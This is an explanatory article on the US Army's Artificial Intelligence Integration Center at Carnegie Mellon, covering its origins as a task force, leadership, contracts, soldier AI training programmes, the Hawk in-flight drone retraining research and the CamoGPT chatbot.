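# The US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (AI2C) in Pittsburgh

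## What is the AI Integration Center, and where does it sit in the Army?

The Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (AI2C) is a small US Army organisation in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, with offices at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff build trial AI systems for Army units, arrange AI training for soldiers and Army civilians, and connect the Army with university researchers and technology companies. It began in October 2018 as the Army AI Task Force and kept that name for at least two years. Until October 2025 it belonged to Army Futures Command, the headquarters in Austin, Texas, that ran the Army's modernisation projects.

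The center has a broad official role for its small size. Park (2021), then a captain on its staff, wrote in *Army's Pittsburgh-based center accelerates development of AI applications* that it leads the Army's AI strategy, coordinates the main development projects and lays the groundwork for using AI across the service. The Army had planned a staff of about 16 for this work.

In machine learning, a program learns patterns from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. According to *Army leaders discuss benefits, challenges with AI systems* (Kimmons, 2019), an Army colonel at the Pentagon's AI office told a conference that a program needs 3.2 million pictures to learn what a person learns from one. The program's output is usually a probability. The task force's director warned at the same conference that users want a clean answer, such as "it's Object X", when the system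 may be only 80 percent confident.

CamoGPT, the center's chatbot, runs on large language models, which are machine-learning systems that have learned from huge amounts of text and write answers to users' requests. A program of record has its own approved budget line and long-term support. A prototype, or trial system, that never becomes one can disappear when its sponsors move on. CamoGPT was not yet a program of record in August 2025, when Comanse (2025), in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*, reported that its developers were trying to make it one.

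### From task force to center

In June 2018, the Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the first version of its department-wide AI office. According to AFCEA's *Army Considering Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, Lieutenant General Bruce Crawford, then the Army's chief information officer, told a conference in Augusta, Georgia, that the Army might form its own task force within 90 days, and he linked the idea to the new joint center. Army Secretary Mark Esper signed the directive creating the task force on 2 October 2018, Inside Defense reported.

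Slides that Douglas Matty presented for the Army AI Task Force in October 2020 list the six tasks it received:

- find the machine learning projects already under way in the Army
- work out how to scale projects up to the whole service
- review policies that keep AI from reaching the Army
- establish a test bed for AI
- write a talent management plan, meaning a plan for finding, training and keeping people with AI skills
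- support the "national mission initiatives", the large joint projects of the Pentagon's AI office

Most of this is coordination, and only the test bed requires building something technical. But Esper also wanted working applications, so from its first month the task force had to make its own AI as well as coordinate other people's. Matty, then the deputy director, described four of the applications in a September 2019 interview with Fox News. One would help the Army match people to jobs, and another would predict when Black Hawk helicopters needed maintenance. The other two served modernisation programmes. AI would help find and rank targets for long-range missiles and artillery, and help crews of the next generation of combat vehicles recognise threats.

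Accounts differ slightly on when the Army chose Carnegie Mellon. The university announced its selection as the task force's hub on 4 December 2018 in *Army AI Task Force Selects Carnegie Mellon as New Hub* (Nagel, 2018), but the task force was already working there. About a month after the launch, General John Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, told an audience in Detroit that the task force was operating mainly from the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, and Breaking Defense reported that the deputy commander was at work there.

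The director, Brigadier General Matthew Easley, told Breaking Defense that the Army usually spread small amounts of money across many universities but this time wanted to concentrate on a few. He was considering satellite offices elsewhere, on the model of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for working with commercial technology firms. He would work near Washington, close to the Pentagon's leaders, while his deputy ran the main office in Pittsburgh.

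The Army formally activated the task force on 1 February 2019 with a ceremony at the robotics center. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Hosts Activation of U.S. Army AI Task Force* (2019) lists the task force's initial priorities as maintenance and logistics, situational awareness, and humanitarian assistance and disaster relief. This list is milder than the one in Matty's interview, which included targeting for long-range weapons. Matty took his list from Esper's directive, which is a better guide to what the Army wanted from Pittsburgh than the military-wide agenda the university drew on at the time.

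Easley expected the task force to have fewer than 20 people, about two-thirds of them in uniform. In March 2019 he said the plan was for about 16, and he had filled half the posts. *AI Task Force taking giant leaps forward* (Sheftick, 2019) reported five officers and two Army employees in the Pittsburgh offices that October, in addition to the administrative section near the Pentagon. The task force also borrowed people for months at a time, including Colonel David Barnes, a West Point philosophy professor who was studying the ethics of AI.

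Published founding dates differ because the directive came in 2018 and the activation in 2019. *Army Creating New Artificial Intelligence-Focused Occupational Specialty and Officer Field* (2025), a Military.com article, traces the center to the task force of 2018. FedTech (2025) reports that the Army and Carnegie Mellon launched AI2C in 2019, and the U.S. Army (2020) dates the task force's activation to February 2019. Both years are defensible, but they refer to the same organization, which took the name AI2C later.

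The center was renamed sometime in the year after 28 October 2020, when Matty's slides still used the old name. The new name was in use by 11 October 2021, when Matty spoke about the "Artificial Intelligence Integration Center" at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army, according to the caption in Hunter (2021), in *AUSA 2021*. Park's article, published the next day, described the center as formerly the task force.

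### What "integration" means in practice

Army Futures Command organised its modernisation work around eight cross-functional teams, each responsible for one area, such as long-range missiles, combat vehicles or training simulators. Much of the center's integration work was advising these teams. Its staff looked at a team's plans, identified where AI might help, and drew up a roadmap for adopting it. By October 2019 all eight teams had visited Pittsburgh, but a visit did not necessarily lead to a project. Matty had said a few weeks earlier that the task force was supporting two of the eight and would spend the next two years working to understand what the others needed.

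The one result Park gives is that, after consulting with one of the teams, the center went from a concept to a working system in 10 months, in time for Project Convergence 2020, a large Army experiment with new technology. He does not name the system or report how well it performed, so the example mainly shows how quickly the center built it.

The center also tried to connect AI work that others had started separately. The Pentagon had more than 500 AI projects in early 2019, according to the same colonel who gave the figure of 3.2 million pictures. Matty's answer was what he called an "AI stack". An algorithm that predicts a helicopter's breakdown is useless without sensors on the aircraft, computers to handle the data and a supply chain that can respond to the warning. It also needs doctrine and trained people. His 2020 slides set out a shared framework for carrying data from the sensor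 to a finished application, so that each new project would not have to build its own.

Matty told Sheftick that the task force's charter required it to support the Pentagon's AI office. The Black Hawk work was partly such support, as an Army-led part of a department-wide maintenance effort. The Pentagon's AI office was then the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later gave way to the Chief Digital and AI Office. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office without changing its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

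Colonel Isaac Faber, a later director, explained the center's purpose differently. He told a conference in October 2024 that AI is an academic field whose researchers are trying to build a general-purpose thinking machine. He said they make things with obvious military uses along the way but are not interested in those uses. The Washington Times (2024) quoted his conclusion: "there's this translation layer that has to happen." On this account, the center needs to know the science well enough to spot what the Army can use, but does not need to advance it.

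The Army AI Strategy, which looks ahead to 2035, guides all of this with five lines of effort, the military's term for strands of work that serve one aim. In Park's summary they are:

1. set the conditions
2. develop the workforce
3. modernise the Army's platforms, meaning its vehicles, aircraft and other equipment
4. establish AI governance and partnerships
5. ensure that the Army adopts and uses AI ethically

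Matty's slides list the task force's own four lines of effort: achieve early wins, establish an Army-wide AI culture, evolve the AI infrastructure, and set the conditions for adoption. These are easy to confuse with the lines of effort in the Army's strategy. The two lists overlap heavily on people and conditions, but ethics is a full line in the Army's strategy and a single bullet under "culture" in the task force's.

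### The directors

Easley was the first director and still held the post on 14 October 2019, when he spoke at a session described in AUSA's *Artificial Intelligence Key to Army Modernization*. Matty, then a colonel, was his deputy and ran the Pittsburgh office. By October 2021 Matty, now titled Dr. rather than colonel, was in charge as Director of Army Artificial Intelligence Capabilities. Faber was director by October 2024, and IDGA's conference programme *Colonel Isaac Faber* gives him nearly the same title as Matty. The dates of the two handovers are not public, and neither is whether anyone has succeeded Faber.

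### After the merger of October 2025

The task force's place in the Army once seemed to be its main advantage. Easley argued in 2018 that earlier modernisation efforts had suffered because different parts of the bureaucracy handled requirements, engineering and science. Army Futures Command, which included the task force, put all three under one four-star general.

That arrangement lasted seven years, until 2 October 2025, when the Army merged Army Futures Command with Training and Doctrine Command, which had run the Army's schools and written its doctrine. The merger created the Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), under General David Hodne. *Transformation and Training Command activated* (Borgeson, 2025) lists three subordinate commands: Recruiting Command, Combined Arms Command, and Futures and Concepts Command. The center is not on that list, and it does not appear in *U.S. Army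 Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM* (Borgeson, 2026), which reports the Futures and Concepts Command's activation on 12 February 2026.

No public source states whom the center now reports to. T2COM is the obvious candidate because it absorbed the center's former parent. Within T2COM, Futures and Concepts Command seems the most likely home, since its 25,000 people handle experiments, requirements and research. This is an inference, however, and the center's training work would fit about as well under Combined Arms Command. The center seems to have survived the merger. In January 2026, DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026) still identified the center as the maker of CamoGPT, and the Army said it would keep the chatbot running.

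The silence is a little odd because the center had been prominent. In August 2025, weeks before the merger, Joseph Welch, the deputy to the head of Army Futures Command, was still presenting it and the Army Software Factory (a sister unit dating from 2021) as the way to spread a basic understanding of AI through the whole force.

### Newer efforts on the same ground

Since then the Army's most visible AI projects have come from elsewhere. Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence) grew out of an exercise that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll held with about 15 chief executives on 16 September 2025. The Deputy Under Secretary of the Army, David Fitzgerald, leads it from Washington. *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA* (Song, 2026) shows that the project was already at work in January 2026, and the Army announced it publicly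 on 5 March.

*Harnessing AI for the future* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes the three teams that ARIA started with. Team Gray is automating the Army's budget process. Team Black is building a "model armory", from which soldiers can request AI models that keep working where an enemy has cut off communications. Team Yellowstone is using AI to predict which parts vehicles will need, beginning at Anniston Army Depot.

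Two of the three resemble earlier goals in Pittsburgh. Predicting maintenance was one of the task force's original assignments, and in 2019 Matty was talking about pushing algorithms "to the tactical edge", which is roughly the purpose of the model armory. The Army nevertheless did not name the center in its announcement of ARIA. The center went to a university and looked for promising small firms, while ARIA began with the heads of some of the world's largest companies and has the backing of a senior official. ARIA also asks anyone who proposes a project to name a long-term owner for the finished system, a sensible precaution against prototypes that nobody adopts.

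The center's role in chatbots has also shrunk somewhat. In 2025 the Army opened its Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace, which offers more than 23 commercial models, and in December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil for some three million personnel. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the center's CamoGPT had caught on when the Army had no service-wide platform and had gone back to being a research and development tool.

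Several Army organizations also work on planning software. A T2COM directorate leads the work on AI for command and control, according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. The same directorate worked with the Army Research Laboratory for more than four years on COA-GPT, a tool that helps staffs generate and compare battle plans, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Combined Arms Command manages VICTOR, a platform for sharing soldiers' practical knowledge, which AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* lists among the Army's major AI programs in 2026.

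## What does Carnegie Mellon provide, and how are soldiers trained?

Carnegie Mellon mainly provides the center with teaching, along with research, a base in Pittsburgh and contact with the city's robotics companies. Its training programmes have brought in far more soldiers than the handful who staffed the Pittsburgh office in 2019. In 2026 university spokesman Chuck Carney counted 150 AI-trained Army personnel in the region, as Aiken reported in *Pentagon to cancel military fellowships at Carnegie Mellon*.

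The 2019 activation ceremony was held in the National Robotics Engineering Center, which housed AI2C's first offices (Mericle, 2019, *How CMU is preparing for the battleground of the future*). At the ceremony, Carnegie Mellon's president, Farnam Jahanian, said the Army would pay its university and industry partners for research, but he did not disclose Carnegie Mellon's share (Mericle, 2019). AI2C has since worked with other universities too. *AFC recognizes Army AI Scholar and Technician Program graduates* (Chapman, 2022) names the University of Wisconsin–Madison as a second training partner.

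### The contracts

The main contract behind the partnership was capped at $70 million over five years. ExecutiveGov reported that the Army wanted a framework for AI innovation and received one bid. The work was due to finish by 6 April 2025, so it would have started in the spring of 2020, a few months before the first soldiers enrolled.

Carnegie Mellon signed a separate agreement, worth $72 million over five years, with the Army Research Laboratory, the Army's own research organisation, and leads a group of universities that do the work. According to Spaces4Learning's *Carnegie Mellon University and Army Research Lab Announce $72M Cooperative Agreement*, it pays for fundamental research that academics can publish, on problems such as making sense of more video and sensor data than human analysts can handle. The agreement is easy to mistake for the $70 million contract, partly because of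 the names. The agreement covers "Advanced Algorithms, Autonomy, and Artificial Intelligence", and Barnett (2023), in *RTC engineer participates in artificial intelligence scholars program*, uses the same phrase for the contract. The laboratory's agreement also gave the task force some of its initial funding.

It is unclear what replaced the $70 million contract, but at least part of the training had already moved to a newer one. *AI Technicians* (Savelka, Kultur and colleagues, 2025), written by people who teach and study one of the programmes, credits funding from an Army contract whose number dates it to fiscal year 2023, but does not give the contract's value. The training also continued past the older contract's April 2025 end date. That month the center was taking applications for the following fiscal year, according to an Army personnel notice, *MILPER 25-139 U.S. Army Futures Command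 Emerging Technology Opportunities* (2025).

### The open call for research

In June 2024 the center opened another route for outside researchers by issuing a broad agency announcement, a standing invitation for researchers to propose their own ways of solving problems the agency describes. It covered basic, applied and advanced research, but not buying hardware or developing one specific system.

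Applicants submitted white papers and proposals, and the center chose among them. This legally qualifies as full and open competition, so the Army can make an award without holding another competition. An award could be an ordinary contract, a grant, or one of several more flexible agreements outside the normal purchasing rules. Applicants could offer to share the cost but did not have to. A company that wanted to collaborate without either side paying the other could negotiate a separate research agreement.

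HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (AI2C)* (2025) reproduces the very broad list of subjects. The center wanted autonomous vehicles that can cross cluttered or underground terrain and survive an attack, programs that learn from only a few examples, and AI that runs on small, rugged computers. It also wanted ways to attack and defend AI systems. Other entries cover how to evaluate a complex system's output, explain its uncertainty, and measure whether it complies with ethical rules. The center could add special topics with their own deadlines when it had money for them. It extended the overall deadline from June 2025 to 16 July 2026.

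### AI Scholars

The AI Scholars programme sends Army officers and a few Army civilians to graduate school. The first class of 20 officers and 5 civilians began a two-year master's course on 31 August 2020, according to Army Futures Command's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Welcomes Inaugural Class of AI Scholars* (2020). All 25 were honoured at a ceremony in Pittsburgh in September 2022. Each had taken a degree in either information systems management, with an emphasis on data analytics, at Carnegie Mellon's public policy school or computational data science at its School of Computer Science. The programme also allows for doctorates.

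The most detailed account by a graduate is Captain Nathaniel Fairbank's January 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute. Fairbank, a member of the second class, supports the programme but thinks the Army is mismanaging it. By his account, the Army looks for senior first lieutenants and junior captains, roughly four years into their careers. It spends more than $350,000 on each officer, including pay while they study, and they owe at least five years of service after graduating. Each class is meant to have about 20 students.

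Those places have been hard to fill. Carnegie Mellon rejected 12 of the Army's 20 nominees for Fairbank's class as academically too weak. The most technical track had room for ten Scholars a year but took only three in 2021. To its credit, the university evidently did not lower its entry standard to suit its customer, but the Army had fewer qualified young officers to send than it had planned for.

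After graduating, soldiers serve what the Army calls a utilization tour at the center, where they apply their degree to Army projects. Chapman says the tour lasts 24 to 36 months, while Fairbank says the standard is two years. Fairbank got permission to leave after one year, which he says most Scholars cannot do.

Civilians seem to have had more freedom. Blaine Perry, a flight test engineer from Redstone Test Center in Alabama, moved his family to Pittsburgh in June 2020 but took nearly all his classes online because of the pandemic. By February 2023 he was back at Redstone as its first chief data scientist, Barnett reported. That was too soon for him to have completed a two-year tour. His new job was to organise the test center's data so that engineers could learn more from past tests.

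### AI Technicians

The AI Technicians programme is shorter and more practical than the training for scholars, who learn to design AI systems. Technicians learn to keep those systems running by setting up computing services, preparing data, installing trained models and watching for faults. Trainees have included officers, warrant officers (technical specialists who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers) and sergeants. Some had only a high school education, while others had graduate degrees.

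The job was loosely defined when the programme began in 2020, and the course has grown along with it. At first the course lasted 16 weeks and mainly trained people to manage cloud computing. It now lasts 32 weeks and also covers Python programming, data engineering and the practical use of machine learning. Chapman called it a 12-month certificate in 2022, which is longer than the university's figures for the teaching alone.

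Trainees study full time and in person. They learn mostly through projects, and software grades their unfinished work as often as they ask, so they can correct mistakes as they go. The second semester includes a 16-week project with the center's staff. Trainees find out what a user needs, prepare the data, build a model, put it into service, then evaluate and improve it. They are assigned to the center afterwards, so the project also introduces them to their future colleagues.

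Sixteen technicians from the second class graduated in 2022. Savelka and colleagues reported 59 trained in the first four years, and Carnegie Mellon's *AI Technicians* page lists 83 after five. The fifth class therefore had about 24 people, near the top of the usual range of 15 to 25.

The teachers have tested their trainees at the start and end of each term. In all three years for which they report results, trainees knew more and were more confident of their abilities at the end than at the start. Final scores also became more consistent. In the first year they ranged from just above the pass mark of 70 to 100, while the fourth class had the highest median and the narrowest spread.

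It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from better teaching, because the Army chose its first trainees somewhat at random and then began picking people with more technical aptitude, and the courses changed every year. Savelka and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The university advertises "superior knowledge retention" over ordinary classroom teaching on its page, but their paper has no classroom group for comparison and does not follow graduates into their careers. There is good evidence that trainees learn the material, but much less on how well they do the job a year or two later.

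### Courses for leaders and users

The center has also offered two courses, Data Driven Leadership and AI User, that do not lead to a posting in Pittsburgh. Judging by their names, the first is for people who make decisions with data and the second is for people who will use AI without building or maintaining it. The Army has published little about the courses' entry rules or enrolment. Carney said Carnegie Mellon's military education reaches more than 1,300 senior officers, but that total covers doctorates, master's degrees and executive courses across the university, not just the center's students.

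### Do graduates have a career path?

Fairbank complains that the Army trains these officers at great expense and then passes them over for promotion. Seven Scholars recently came up for promotion from captain to major, and the Army selected four. The Army normally promotes more than 80 percent of captains to major on time.

With only seven people, the result could easily be bad luck. If each had an 80 percent chance, four or fewer would succeed about 15 percent of the time. Fairbank says it is no anomaly, and his better evidence is the career timeline. A promotion board considers captains about four and a half years after they reach that rank. Before then they need six months of professional military schooling and at least a year in a "key developmental" job, such as commanding a company. The Scholars programme takes another four years, two at university and two at the center. Together these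 take at least five and a half years, a year more than captains have, before counting moves and delays.

The Army's rating system makes this worse. Promotion to major usually takes at least three "Most Qualified" ratings, and a senior officer may give that rating to no more than half of the people they rate. At the center, Scholars compete for those ratings with other Scholars, so an officer who would stand out in an ordinary battalion can leave Pittsburgh with a below-average mark on a thin record. Fairbank adds that the center's talent management post was vacant for a year while the rejected officers were making important career decisions, and that the center had gone more than a year without a permanent director.

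The Army's main response to the wider problem is 49B, a new officer specialty in AI and machine learning. In August 2025, Joseph Welch of Army Futures Command said the service still had not decided whether AI skills should be a career field or an extra qualification, FedTech reported. The Army created 49B on 31 October and announced it at the end of December. Officers could apply from 5 January to 6 February 2026 to transfer, according to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025), and those selected were to change specialty by 1 October. The Army planned to introduce the specialty in phases, according to Federal News Network's *Army launches AI and machine-learning career path for officers* (2025).

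The new specialists will receive graduate-level training and then build, deploy and maintain AI systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025). Applicants did not need to be AI Scholars, though a strong technical background helped. The Army did not say how many officers it wanted.

49B fills a gap for Scholars who want to work on AI full time, but it does less for those who want to remain infantry or logistics officers, whom Fairbank thinks the Army most needs to keep. He saw infantry officers at the center build the best infantry tools because they had led the soldiers who would use them. He would rather have the branches count AI work toward promotion, as the logistics branch already does for data jobs. That change attracted two Scholars, one from the infantry and one from the engineers. He also wants officers to finish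 their military schooling before or during graduate school, and to be free to interrupt their tours at the center. Creating 49B makes none of these changes, and the cap on top ratings will still apply wherever many AI officers serve under the same senior rater.

Sergeants who train as AI technicians also cannot join 49B, which is closed to enlisted soldiers, though the Army is considering opening it to warrant officers. The Army Software Factory, the center's sister unit in Texas, had the same problem. Its sergeants learned to build software, did that work for two years, and then had to return to their old jobs. One official admitted the Army was "hemorrhaging this talent to industry" but had no figures for the losses, according to DefenseScoop's *After ‘hemorrhaging talent,’ the Army created a path for NCOs* (2026). The Army now lets these sergeants become software warrant officers in exchange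 for six more years of service. The first three completed their basic course in mid-2026. A similar route for AI technicians would be an obvious next step.

No independent study has yet measured how many of the center's graduates stay in the Army. The nearest evidence is a 2025 article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, which used pilot surveys to argue that specialist career fields keep officers who would otherwise leave. That supports the idea behind 49B, but the surveys covered the Army in general. Most Scholars have not yet had the chance to leave, because their service obligations only begin to expire in 2027. Fairbank notes that graduates of one of their degree programs had a median starting salary of $150,000 in 2024.

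### The fellowship decision and the robotics forum

In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended a Pentagon fellowship program, separate from AI2C, at Carnegie Mellon and 21 other institutions from that autumn, citing bias at the schools. These senior service college fellowships let experienced officers spend a year at a civilian institution. The Pentagon wanted partners with few links to "adversaries" and little public opposition to the department, and its list of possible replacements included Hillsdale College and Liberty University.

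The decision affected five military students at Carnegie Mellon, and fellows already enrolled could finish the academic year. Carney said it did not affect master's or doctoral degrees, certificates, training programmes, research or cooperative agreements. If so, the center's programmes were safe. Weeks earlier, CNN had named Carnegie Mellon among 35 schools where serving troops might lose tuition assistance for graduate study. That could be more serious for the center's programmes, but it is uncertain whether such a ban would cover officers whom the Army itself assigns to a degree, as it does the Scholars.

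In June 2026 Carnegie Mellon hosted the US Army Robotics, AI & Autonomy Forum at its new Robotics Innovation Center, a 150,000-square-foot building on a former mill site. In its listing for the two-day event, AI2C invited government laboratories, large contractors, small firms and academics to meet Army officials and demonstrate equipment. The listing shows that AI2C was still active under its own name eight months after its parent command ceased to exist. Attendance was free, according to Hoodline's *Pittsburgh Courts Defense Dollars With CMU Robotics Forum* (2026), an AI-assisted local report published during the event. The report names no resulting contracts.

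The fellowships and the forum served different purposes. Hegseth objected to where senior officers learn strategy, while the Army went to Pittsburgh for engineers and robots. The Pentagon can distrust the university's politics and still want its technology, but the center would be in a difficult position if that distrust spread to technical degrees.

### The argument over military research on campus

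Some academics distrust the relationship for the opposite reason: they think the military has too much influence over the university. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue this in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, using 7,187 Pentagon funding documents issued between 2007 and 2023. Gururaja was at Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science.

Widder and colleagues argue that military funding greatly weakens the moral distinction researchers often draw between basic research, which has no particular use in view, and applied research, which might lead to a weapon. One Pentagon fellowship funds "blue sky" ideas but requires them to relate to long-term national security needs. In a call for basic research on laser sensing, the Army suggests that the work could help aim artillery. Scientists who want the money learn to describe their problems as the military would, and can still tell themselves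 that the eventual use is someone else's concern.

The Pentagon supplied 42 percent of Carnegie Mellon's research funding, and only two universities received more Pentagon funding. Carnegie Mellon's policy is that academics should normally be free to publish military-funded work, but it allows restricted research in some semi-autonomous units and, as an exception, in academic departments. Its computer science school also distinguishes weapons research from other military research. Under that distinction, an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher was not weapons research because the university had not mounted a weapon on it.

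The documents are strong evidence of what the Pentagon wanted from academics but weaker evidence that academics changed course, because Widder and colleagues read requests for proposals and did not trace what researchers did with the money. They also say that scientists and the military influence each other, with scientists' promises shaping what the military asks for. The center's call came after their collection ends, but it fits their description fairly well because it invites basic and applied research together under a list of Army interests. Applicants would at least have known that the Army was the customer.

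At the 2019 ceremony, Jahanian said the work would take soldiers out of danger and save billions of dollars in maintenance, and that the university was obliged to use its talents for national defence. Army Secretary Mark Esper said self-driving convoys might have saved soldiers who were killed on routine supply runs in Iraq. Army representatives also argued that adversaries were already developing military AI, according to WITF's *CMU, U.S. Army Partner To Create AI For Future Wars*.

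WITF contrasted this with a 2017 open letter in which Elon Musk and more than 100 other technology leaders warned that autonomous weapons could be hacked or turned on innocent people. It also interviewed Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about such weapons. He thought the United States had little choice but to invest, and expected nearly all military uses of AI to be uncontroversial, but he feared a "flash war" in which opposing algorithms escalate a crisis faster than people can react.

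Jahanian promised that the partnership would open a discussion on campus about the ethics of each technology. Esper and General John Murray said that many more ethical discussions were needed before the task force worked on fully autonomous weapons. These assurances concern what the Army will do with the technology, but Widder and colleagues also ask who chooses the research questions. The university's policy offers only partial protection there, because it defends a scientist's right to publish results, but a scientist who needs the Pentagon's money still has to propose something the Pentagon wants.

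## What has the center built?

The task force's first projects, which Matty described in 2019, were in helicopter maintenance, job matching and target recognition. The center later became better known for CamoGPT.

### The first three projects

The Black Hawk project built on about 15 years of Army work on condition-based maintenance, which means servicing a machine when its sensors show wear instead of at fixed intervals. The task force's algorithms used readings from the helicopter's sensors to predict when it would need work. Matty told Fox News he wanted predictions further ahead, and eventually for each aircraft as well as for the fleet. The application would pass its warnings to flight crews.

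Major Kevin Goulding was writing the assignment application for branch managers, the officials who decide where officers go next. It used data on soldiers' education and experience to draft job assignments, which the manager could then change. Software of this kind usually scores how well each person fits each post, then searches for the set of pairings with the best total. Goulding told Sheftick that he was mostly adapting existing algorithms, "not making new math".

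For the recognition project, the task force borrowed from the robotics center downstairs, whose engineers already used 360-degree cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The software was meant to pick out military vehicles and equipment in the images. Matty expected to have a prototype sensor package for combat vehicles in January 2020. For long-range artillery, he wanted software that could find targets in commercial satellite pictures and drone footage. It would draw on Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to use AI in intelligence work.

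It is unclear whether the Army fielded, handed over or dropped each of the three projects. Matty and Goulding described unfinished work, and Park's 2021 article on the center mentions none of the projects. That omission is weak evidence that soldiers weren't using them by then, since Park, a staff officer promoting the center, would probably have mentioned a system in use.

The center built an unnamed system in ten months for Project Convergence 2020. It was probably for long-range weapons or combat vehicles, the two modernisation areas that the task force's founding directive singled out. It may well have involved recognising targets, but this is a guess.

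### Retraining a drone in flight

A recognition model trained before a mission can identify only the threats in its training data. If the enemy changes its camouflage or brings a new vehicle, the model may miss the threat until someone collects new pictures and trains a replacement. Lieutenant Colonel Eric Sturzinger has worked on this problem with computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon. GDIT, a defence contractor, identified him in 2026 as the center's director of research and engagements.

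The Hawk system is more a university research project with an Army co-author than a product of the center. Army Futures Command paid for part of the work, along with the Navy and the National Science Foundation. Blakley (2023) summarised the military case for Hawk in *New Paper*: commanders cannot count on a good connection to a distant data centre. Hawk therefore does much of its computing close to the fighting.

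Sturzinger, Harkes and colleagues (2024), in *Edge-Based Live Learning for Robot Survival*, describe how it works:

1. Operators train a weak first model on a few pictures of the target, 20 in the main example.
2. Each drone cuts its video into small tiles, and the model scores every tile for how likely it is to show the target.
3. The drone sends a small number of high-scoring tiles to a person, who marks each one as a target or a false alarm.
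4. When the person has confirmed enough new targets, Hawk trains a better model, either on the drone or on a remote computer, and installs it during the mission.
5. The drones share the confirmed targets with one another, and the cycle repeats.

The original version could do this over a radio link of 12 kilobits per second, which is slower than an old dial-up modem.

In one experiment, seven computers stood in for drones and searched a public collection of aerial photographs for roundabouts. The researchers scored each model on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means finding every target without a false alarm. The first model scored 0.20. Its replacement, installed after 146 seconds, scored 0.29, and by 388 seconds the score had reached 0.45. The final model scored 0.62.

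The photographs were divided into 252,225 tiles, of which only 336 showed a roundabout. Hawk sent 4,117 tiles for labelling, less than 2 percent of the total, and these included 272 of the 336 that showed a roundabout.

These are good results for a system that began with 20 examples, but the test was easier than real use would be. A program took the place of the human labeler and always returned the right label after one second. A real operator would need more than an hour of nonstop, faultless work to label 4,117 tiles at that speed. The targets were also roundabouts, which don't move and aren't concealed.

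Sturzinger and colleagues then asked whether learning in flight would help a drone survive. In their model, the chance of surviving until time *t* is

S(t) = e^(−α(1−β)γt)

Here α is the rate at which threats arrive, β is the share of threats the drone detects, and γ is the chance that an undetected threat destroys it. The model assumes that the drone can defeat any threat it detects. Suppose ten threats arrive each hour and each undetected one has a 10 percent chance of destroying the drone. A drone that detects 5 percent of threats has about a 39 percent chance of surviving an hour, while one that detects 70 percent has about a 74 percent chance.

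Better detection during the mission therefore makes a large difference if the drone survives long enough to learn. Blakley (2024) points out in *Learning to Survive* that a drone that rarely encounters threats is safer but collects too few examples of them to get good at detection.

False alarms matter too, because each one wastes a countermeasure such as a flare or a burst of chaff. The best policy with an unlimited supply was to react to almost anything suspicious, but drones with a limited supply had to react more selectively and missed more real threats. In the simulations where an undetected threat was fatal 10 percent of the time, missions with 20,000 countermeasures or fewer had almost no chance of success. No small drone carries close to 20,000 flares, so Hawk looks much closer to being useful for finding things than for protecting the aircraft that carries it.

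Carnegie Mellon University reported that the team began adding radar to Hawk in 2024 but had made only early attempts at classifying objects. In March 2024 the center also tested drones with a cavalry squadron in Germany. The roundabout results come from public photographs, not from those flights, so they don't show how the center's drones performed with soldiers.

### CamoGPT

CamoGPT reached far more people than anything else the center is known to have built. Work began in the autumn of 2023, the center released it in the spring of 2024, and by August 2025 it had 75,000 users, Comanse reported. DefenseScoop put daily use in the thousands, so many of the 75,000 probably used it only occasionally.

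Eight people built and ran it: three service members, four contract software developers and a contract team lead. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the team, said everyone contributed code. The team took language models that Meta, Google, Mistral and others had already trained and published, and ran them on military networks instead of training its own. This made sense for such a small team, because training a large model from scratch takes huge amounts of data and computing power, while the Army's most pressing problem was that soldiers could not safely paste sensitive documents into a public chatbot.

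CamoGPT runs on NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network, and SIPRNet, its network for secret information. In August 2025 it had no internet access, though the team wanted to add it. The chatbot therefore could not look up recent events and had to rely on its models' training or on what users gave it.

Tradewind AI, a site that carries the Pentagon AI office's listing for CamoGPT, describes four main functions. Users can upload documents and ask questions about them, share a set of files and prompts with colleagues, or upload a spreadsheet and ask for summaries and charts. They can also connect the model to their own tools, such as a small program for a particular task.

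The document function uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant text and gives it to the model along with the question. Suppose a lieutenant wants to know how a "screen" differs from a "guard", two missions in which one unit protects a larger one. The lieutenant uploads the Army's manual on tactics and types the question. Such systems usually split a document into short passages and convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They convert the question the same way and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

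Here the best matches would be the manual's definitions of a screen, which mainly gives early warning of the enemy, and a guard, which also fights to gain time for the main force. The software gives the model those passages and the question, and the model writes a short answer from them.

The model has not learned any doctrine. If the lieutenant asks again the next day without the manual, the model will rely on what it learned in training, which may include the ordinary meanings of "screen" and "guard". The method can also fail if the search picks the wrong passages or the manual is out of date, and the answer may be worded just as confidently. Comanse noted that chatbots like CamoGPT often carry a warning about invented answers.

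Doyle thought a model trained on Army material would handle the service's acronyms better and base its advice on doctrine. Analysts at TRAC, a separate Army research and analysis center, had already used a small open model to summarise documents during Project Convergence in 2022. According to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024), it often did well but struggled with text full of Army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment.

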